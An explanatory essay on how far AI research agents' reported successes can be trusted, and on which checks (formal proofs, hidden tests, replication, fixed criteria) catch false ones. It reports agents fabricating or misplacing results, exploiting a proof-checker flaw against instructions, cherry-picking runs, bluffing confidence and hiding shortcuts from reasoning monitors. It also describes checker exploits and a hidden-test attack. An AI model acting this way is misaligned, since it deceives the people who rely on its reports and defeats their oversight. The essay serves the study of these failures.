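| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the baseline method are wrong | 15 |
| Results typed into the code appear as computed | 2 |

Many papers had several of these problems. Only the last row is clearly invention. A claim of work never done can instead result from a mistake. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of model at two settings, but its launch script omitted one setting for all four. It then built its completion check from the same script, so the check counted 41 of 41 runs as finished although four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found this sort of lenient self-checking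 in 58.

A paper can also fail on integrity without claiming a false breakthrough. No paper met the scientist's full standard, and some agents said so. In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed the target, then wrote the paper around that outcome instead of trying another method. The judge found that half of the papers claimed work the agent never did, which is the closest match in this study to a fabricated success.

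The slowest agents were among the worst on integrity, but for any one agent, run time had no clear relation to integrity. These results don't show agents cheating more the longer they fail, as some of the evidence on manipulation suggests they do, but a long run is only a rough sign of repeated failure.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined the same papers to find out whether the agents had made up their unsupported numbers. Human annotators checked 211 reported results from a sample of the papers against the agents' files and found 53 that the files didn't support. In 47 of those cases, the number existed but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files, though they could be real values that the agent computed and never saved.

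After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misplaced. In one case, a paper reported the baseline's score as its own method's. In another case, a single run's result appeared as an average over three runs. A figure of 1.57 for a quantum circuit's overhead matched only a log line recording that one step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Most of this looks like careless bookkeeping, but we can't tell from the count whether it was innocent. Careless errors should make results look worse about as often as better, so one test would be to check how often the misplaced numbers made results look better.

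If the errors are careless, the contracts in the previous section would do little to prevent them, because a penalty can't deter mistakes that the agent doesn't detect. Better checking would help more. The obvious check, searching the files for a reported number, catches invented numbers but accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in this study. An AI verifier that was given the same evidence as the annotators accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers.

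Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the number's label in the files. Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were correct. But more than half of the numbers it left uncertified also had proper support, so a Principal who treated every uncertified number as false would mostly be rejecting sound results.

### A second judge passes twice as many

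Since GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under the same rules. Claude passed 12 on integrity, compared with the original judge's six, overturning seven failures and one pass. If Claude graded the other papers the same way, roughly 85 of the 135 would fail instead of 114. The sample is too small to put much weight on that estimate, but the 84% failure rate clearly depends on which model does the grading.

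The judges agreed more on the ranking. Both placed OpenAI's agents first, ahead of Anthropic's and the open-weight models (which anyone can download), so GPT-6 Astra's first place doesn't seem to come only from scoring its own work leniently.

A judge of this kind checks only a few numbers in each paper, usually the headline ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the integrity items, but the tracing program could certify only 14% of its numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers hypothesize that Claude Opus 5.5's headline numbers are right but much of the rest is hard to trace. If so, a Principal who spot-checks the main result would overestimate how reliable the rest of the paper is.

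### A flaw in the proof checker

Gaming a test is easier to identify when researchers can see how the agent passed it. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematics problems, some unsolved conjectures, and a program that checked their proofs. According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), the researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that they would detect any attempt.

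The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one of them found a flaw that made the checker accept invalid proofs, and word of it spread through the agents' shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents began submitting apparent solutions to the remaining problems.

Nine agents exploited the flaw deliberately, and five more did so after some initial reluctance. Another 24 refused, and some of these reported the others. The remaining 62 never noticed the flaw. So 14% of all the agents cheated, or 37% of those that knew about the flaw. If all 34 remaining problems counted as solved, 48% of the recorded solutions would be false. In that case the false proofs also arrived about twice as fast as the real ones, and Klein's contract can't induce honesty when faking is faster than honest work.

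An agent can also game a measure by running many trials and reporting the best, which doesn't require bypassing any check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew what they were doing. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

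A reviewer can miss this because each analysis may be sound on its own. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents analysed data from a well-known minimum wage study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, compared with 86% in earlier work by Miao and colleagues. But an agent that tries several sound methods and reports the most favourable result still overstates its evidence. The paper estimates this overstatement by rerunning the agents, then corrects the p-value. How selectively an agent reports results depends on both the model and the setting, so a model that reports fairly in one setting may be selective in another.

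### Invented results

*MLR-Bench* (2025), a set of 201 machine-learning research tasks, reported a much higher rate, with coding agents producing fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of cases. That figure doesn't show how common fabrication is, because it also counts results that were invalid for other reasons. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found little open fabrication in the newer papers, where the judge marked only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values as failed.

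Other studies report fabrication but don't give a usable rate. An evaluation of the AI Scientist, an early system that writes whole papers, found made-up numbers in its manuscripts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) ran three agents in 13 fields of computer science and also found fabricated results, but it identifies weak experiments as the biggest problem.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises the most extreme result, which comes from Chen's 2025 work on a system called EviBound. An agent whose only safeguard against false claims was its prompt claimed success on all eight of its tasks, and verification confirmed none of them. If an agent reports success whatever happens, its reports carry no information, so a Principal who receives one should not change her belief. Eight tasks is a small sample, and the result is statistically compatible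 with up to 31% of such claims being real. The false claims disappeared when the system verified the work before accepting a claim.

Checking also worked in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), where agents wrote papers on two topics that human researchers had already worked on. A lead agent gave parts of each project to subagents, which made up or misrepresented results five times. The lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. Seven of the 11 people asked for a forecast expected the agent to cherry-pick its results, but the agents dropped their more marketable early claims as negative results came in. Two papers are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a finished report can be much more reliable than the work behind it, provided something is assigned to check that work for errors first.

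### Overstating the chance of success

An agent can also mislead the Principal before any research begins by exaggerating its chances of success so that she gives it the job. It is normally hard to tell whether such an agent is mistaken or bluffing. The experiment in *The Confidence Game* removes this doubt by telling a language model its true probability of success on each task. The model then reports high or low confidence and earns a fee if the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds.

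The model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks, which it would probably complete, and on 56% of hard tasks, which it would probably fail. A confident report was therefore only 1.8 times as likely for an easy task as for a hard one. If easy and hard tasks are equally common, a confident report should raise the user's belief that the task is easy from 0.50 to 0.64, whereas the same report from an honest agent would raise it to 1.

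The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. It claimed high confidence on a hard task 72% of the time in situations where a perfectly calculating agent would always do so. It seems to have underestimated how much the user trusted it. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that she would delegate after a confident report, when she was certain to.

The researchers also tested the model on real tasks, using multiple-choice mathematics questions and having it estimate its chances of answering correctly. It overstated its accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points when asked directly, with no fee involved, and by 19 points in the game. About half of its overconfidence in the game was therefore miscalibration that existed without the incentive, and the incentive added the rest. When it claimed to be at least 90% confident, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time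 inside.

A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Learning how the agent bluffs would recover less than a third of that loss, because most of the loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain. The experiment deliberately used a bad incentive, a fee that doesn't depend on success. The results are good evidence that a model will bluff for such a fee, but not evidence of how often agents bluff under other terms.

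### Why one agent can have two rates

Most of these studies report what share of an agent's claims or papers are false. The bandit models instead require the probability that an agent will report a success when its project has produced nothing, and the two numbers can differ widely.

Suppose an agent always reports its real successes and also claims success in one failure out of five. Then 5% of its reported successes would be false on tasks it solves 80% of the time, compared with 79% on tasks it solves 5% of the time. Tests built from open research problems, which agents rarely solve, will therefore tend to show a high share of false successes even if the agent misreports its failures no more often than on routine work.

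| Study | What counted as false | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Inference after coding agents* (November 2026) | An analysis that AI reviewers judged unsound | As low as 0.5% |
| Lee and colleagues (October 2026) | A paper with at least one integrity failure | 84% |
| *The Confidence Game* (October 2026) | High confidence on a task the model would probably fail | 56% |
| Infobae (September 2026) | An agent that used a flaw in the checker | 14% |
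| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) | A false result left in the final draft | None found in two papers |
| EviBound (2025) | A claimed success that verification didn't confirm | 8 of 8 |
| *MLR-Bench* (May 2025) | Fabricated or invalidated results | About 80% |

The 80% from 2025 and the 84% from 2026 can't be used to judge whether agents improved, because the tasks and the definitions of failure were different. It is fairer to compare models that took the same test. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on six of its 15 papers and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 11. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 passed on none, and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. These results are weak evidence of progress, because with 15 papers per model, a difference as large as the one between the two OpenAI models would arise by chance about one time in seven.

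It's also unclear how human researchers would score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* mentions an attempt to replicate 18 published studies involving language models, in which none of the studies whose code ran could be fully reproduced. A rule that fails a paper for a single mismatch between its text and its code would probably fail many human papers too.

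None of these figures comes from agents doing ordinary paid research. The rate in that work could be lower, because most of it is easier than an open scientific problem, or higher, if agents behave better when they recognise a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety documents for Google's model of that name, notes that the model is much more aware of being tested and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results.

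### Shortcuts that the written reasoning leaves out

A measured rate can also fall because the agent's misbehaviour has become harder to see. Developers look for shortcuts partly by monitoring a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. If training penalises shortcuts that appear in that text, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them.

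Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them, and after such training it takes 80 and mentions 40. A Principal who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would conclude that the training had reduced shortcuts by 56%, when it had reduced them by only 20%. She would be misled as she would be by the Agent that hides its failures, though here the concealment could arise without any plan to deceive.

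Developers can accidentally train on a model's written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the oversight signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. This exposure makes the model's written reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the model learned to hide anything.

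Google's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes, states the policy that follows from this: "we avoid training directly against our monitors". According to his summary, Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default. He says the model can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a reason to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. If that holds for other models, monitoring should work best on difficult research, where an agent that hid its reasoning would be less likely to succeed.

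## Which results come closest to a breakthrough that cannot be forged?

A check on reported successes is more useful when it catches more of the false ones. When the Agent on the catalyst project made up successes at a rate of 0.1 a month, a success reported just before the firm gave up raised the firm's belief only from 0.08 to 0.33. If the firm tested every reported success and the test caught most fakes, a report that passed would raise its belief much more.

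| Share of fakes the check catches | How much a success that passes multiplies the odds | Belief after a late success that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 501 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 5,001 | 0.998 |

A conclusive breakthrough corresponds to a check that catches every false success, and computer-checked proof comes closest. The other checks follow in rough order of how easily a false success gets past them.

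### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. A written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

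The success came when most people thought it unlikely, as in the exponential model. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions that Claude had put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. If a reader started from that estimate, seeing the proof pass a check that catches 99% of false proofs would raise it only to about 5%. To be 99% sure, the reader would need a check that let through fewer than one in about 200,000 false proofs.

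The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for doing so. Experts in number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

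On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) logged many of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof, but anyone with enough computing power could repeat them.

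### Bugs in the checker

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. That is extremely unlikely to happen by accident, but an agent that looks for bugs is harder to guard against.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. The Lean developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An outside checker called nanoda did not have the same bug. But Kumar demonstrated that one false proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda, according to Lean's release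 notes (2026).

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the Lean community now has 36 checkers, including Breitner's own con-leche, which comes with a formal proof of its correctness. According to the full certification statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints, con-leche and a second formally verified checker cannot accept a false proof unless set theory is flawed. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

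Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But the worry that agents might exploit such bugs is reasonable, because Google DeepMind's agents used a flaw in their proof checker, or possibly in the software around it.

### What the formal statement leaves to people

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. The Navier–Stokes problem, for example, is to determine whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth. Mathematicians have long known that it stays smooth for some time, so a formal version that left out "for all time" would be easy to prove and would have little value.

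Such mistakes do occur. In a January forum thread, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed a claimed solution that relied on a public Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Skrivan remembered that version as mostly AI-generated and thought the statement was wrong. The Riemann proof avoided this difficulty because its statement came from a widely used library, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof.

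A correct formal statement can still be narrower than its announcement. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous prize problem. Physicist and blogger Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. If Woit is right, the proof is valid but doesn't count toward the prize. A Principal who had promised a bonus for "existence" would have to decide whether the weak form qualified.

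A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper it accompanies is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to put the argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean accepted the theorem even though the written argument was wrong.

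They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and uses a different argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A Principal who wants only the theorem has it, but somebody still needs to check the paper if the Principal also wants an argument that others can build on.

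### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. About 45% came with checkable proof code, according to a count by the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports 42%, counting main results instead of manuscripts.

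The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 manuscripts made up 2.4% of the collection after one day, so the error rate is at least that high. Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the work to be right or fixable, but that he also expected some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

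Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. The number of failures doesn't affect whether a computer-checked theorem is true, but it does affect how likely an unchecked manuscript is to be correct. If a model failed on 3,600 problems and wrote a convincing false proof for 1% of them, 36 false results would be mixed in with the real ones. Knowing the number of attempts would help a Principal here, just as she needs it to interpret a best benchmark score.

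Formalising every result used to be impractical. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites an old rule of thumb that each page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours to formalise, and guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI's system formalised it in 17 hours, after spending 88 hours on the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. This compares a person's working hours with a machine's elapsed time, so it exaggerates the saving if many copies of the system worked in parallel. Still, checking added only about a fifth to the time spent finding the solution, which makes it hard to justify paying for a mathematical breakthrough that hasn't been formally checked.

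### Automatic scorers and their loopholes

Many problems have no proof to check, but a program can compute a score for them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes programs, scores their output and builds on the best ones. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). They had to design the scoring code carefully because the system was good at finding loopholes in it.

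Rounding alone can create a false breakthrough. Suppose the task is to place 100 points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart, and the scorer accepts any distance between 0.999 and 1.001. The Agent can put 50 points in one tiny cluster and 50 in another, one unit away. Every pair with a point in each cluster then counts, which gives a score of 2,500. With exact distances, the maximum is at most 729, because two circles of radius 1 cross at no more than two points, so any two points share at most two neighbours at distance 1.

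Anyone who knew that limit would notice the fake, but on an open problem the limit may be unknown, and the Principal is hoping for a surprisingly high score. The Principal can guard against this by letting the Agent search with the fast scorer and then rechecking the winner with exact arithmetic. A result that passes is nearly as good as a proof, but only of what it exhibits. For example, an arrangement with 500 unit distances would prove that 500 is possible but would not rule out 501.

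Most research scores have no exact version to check them against. In Meta's system, a bug in ordinary evaluation code gave some of the agents perfect scores, and no theorem provided an upper bound that would have exposed it.

### How a hidden test wears out

A hidden test makes a score harder to game because the Agent can't see the questions. But each score reveals a little about the answers, and an Agent allowed to submit without limit can combine this information.

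A hidden test might have 500 yes-or-no questions about whether a compound works. The Agent submits lists of random guesses and sees their scores. It reverses every list that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of all the lists. A list that scored slightly above half is slightly more likely than not to be right on any given question, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

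| Random lists submitted | Expected score of the majority vote on the hidden test | Accuracy on new compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 50% |
| 500 | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 50% |

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015 and proposed a defence called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the Agent's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 4.5 points, about two standard errors, 500 random lists would typically raise the displayed score only once, to about 55%. The defence also hides real gains smaller than the margin, and most gains in AI research are small.

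The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in the same year, compares each result on the hidden data with the result on the data the Agent can see. If the two roughly agree, the Agent receives only the visible result. If they disagree, it receives the hidden result with some noise added. The hidden data therefore become less reliable as a test mainly when the Agent overfits.

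Current practice relies more on keeping the answers out of reach, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did. The agents that misused held-out test data in the study by Lee and colleagues did not need a clever attack, because the data were in their files. The safest hidden test is one the Agent takes only once, so the Principal has to keep paying for new questions.

### Independent replication

Replication can catch a lucky result without hidden answers, because the result is unlikely to occur again when a second team repeats the experiment. Klein's contract uses the same idea with one team, paying the Agent only if more successes follow the first.

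The benefit depends on what the two teams share. Suppose an experiment succeeds 80% of the time on a good catalyst and 5% of the time on a bad one. Of that 5%, 4 percentage points come from luck and 1 comes from a flaw that every team would reproduce, such as a contaminated ingredient.

| Successful experiments in a row | Odds multiplied by, if all errors are independent | Odds multiplied by, with the shared flaw |
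|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 256 | 55 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 51 |

With the shared flaw, the first replication helps a great deal because it nearly rules out luck, but the second doesn't help at all. Further repetition can't distinguish a good catalyst from a contaminated one, so one team that bought its ingredients elsewhere would provide more useful evidence than ten that used the original supplier.

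This is especially a concern when AI agents replicate one another's work. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, and a second model that starts from the first one's code inherits its bugs. This is less of a problem for proof checkers than for most of science, because different people wrote them in different languages. However, all of them would still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

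Replication also costs as much, or nearly as much, as the original work. Repeating a large training run means paying for it again, whereas rechecking the Riemann proof took one computer less than half an hour.

### Criteria fixed in advance

A result can be accurate and replicable in principle but still misleading if someone chose what to measure after seeing the data. Meta encountered this problem when it built an AI agent to help its staff with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that makes it hard for the agent to report invented numbers. The language model chooses which analyses to run, but ordinary code computes every figure, and a report goes out only if each table can be traced to one of those computations.

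The agent still helped people reach false conclusions. In several sessions, it suggested p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. For example, it recommended leaving out days with unfavourable results. Some users asked for any seven-day period in which their change had a significant effect, and the agent occasionally gave them one.

In a 28-day experiment on a change that has no effect, each of the four separate weeks has a 5% chance of looking significant. The chance that at least one does is 19%, and checking the 18 other seven-day windows raises it further. Someone who also checks ten unrelated metrics will find a significant week at least 87% of the time. Every number in the resulting report would be correct. Daley and colleagues point out that such searches used to be limited because they took an analyst hours, whereas the agent answers in seconds.

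Meta now audits completed sessions for this behaviour. People and agents may look anywhere while debugging, but a decision to launch should be based on metrics, success criteria and a duration that the team fixed before the experiment. A firm that doesn't want to fix the duration can use an e-process, as long as it fixes the hypothesis in advance and doesn't choose the data afterwards.

Writing down the criteria takes almost no effort. Most of the work comes when the data contain a surprise, because the team then has to run a new experiment before it can count the surprise as a success. This check is also the weakest of the five on its own. At the usual threshold, one ineffective change in 20 passes by luck, and an Agent that forges its data can satisfy any criterion. But the other checks depend on it. The Lean community could certify the Riemann proof in a day largely because mathematicians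 had agreed on the statement beforehand.

| Check | Main cost | False successes that remain | Research it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Putting the argument into formal language | Proofs of the wrong statement | Anything that depends on observation |
| Automatic scorer | Closing loopholes | Loopholes nobody has found | Explanations, and claims that nothing better exists |
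| Hidden test | Fresh questions | Lucky winners, and success only on questions like those in the test | Problems with no known answers to hide |
| Independent replication | Repeating the work | Errors that the teams share | Unique events and very expensive runs |
| Criteria fixed in advance | A new experiment for every surprise | Luck, forged data and badly chosen criteria | Exploration, before anyone knows what to look for |

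### Could anyone recognise a solution to alignment?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could tell that a proposed solution works, and AI's progress on problems with clear checks has made the question more pressing. After the Riemann proof, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, predicted that the methods would "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If alignment can't be definitely tested, AI research agents will speed up the work that makes systems more capable before the work that makes them safe.

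Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, including in alignment research. Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) argues that this checking is harder for conceptual work, such as an argument that a training method will stay safe in much more capable systems, than for experiments on existing AI systems, whose results others can check in the usual ways. Carlsmith hopes that AI agents can first speed up the experimental work and that its results will then help people judge the conceptual work.

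Researchers have already tested some alignment methods against a hidden answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the goal. Because the researchers had planted it, they knew for certain which teams had succeeded.

Pessimists mainly object that the most important test can't be run in advance. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that a solution has to work on the first critical try, when a system is capable enough that a failure would be irreversible. Good behaviour in weaker systems, or in systems that can detect supervision, may not carry over. In 2023, John Wentworth argued that people who don't understand a problem well enough to solve it are also badly placed to judge the work of those they hire to solve it, whether human or AI.

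Much of the disagreement is over how many failed solutions would look like successes. Passing a safety test resembles a month without a breakdown, which is evidence only if a bad system could have failed. Suppose one in five alignment methods that don't work produces a system that recognises every test and passes it, while the other four produce systems that eventually fail one. Then passing tests can raise the odds that a method works at most fivefold, so a belief that starts at 0.5 can never exceed 0.83. If only one bad method in 1,000 produced such a system, the belief could reach 0.999.

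Nobody knows the real share. Planted flaws give an estimate for the kinds of flaw researchers think to plant. A high share is more plausible because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. A proof checker can't settle the question either, because nobody has written a formal statement of "does what people intend" for it to check.

The optimists' case is strongest for research that finds flaws. Once an agent has shown how to make a model misbehave, other people can repeat the demonstration, much as they can check a counterexample to a conjecture. A claim that no dangerous flaws remain can't be checked this way, so a Principal who pays for it has to rely on how hard somebody tried to disprove it.
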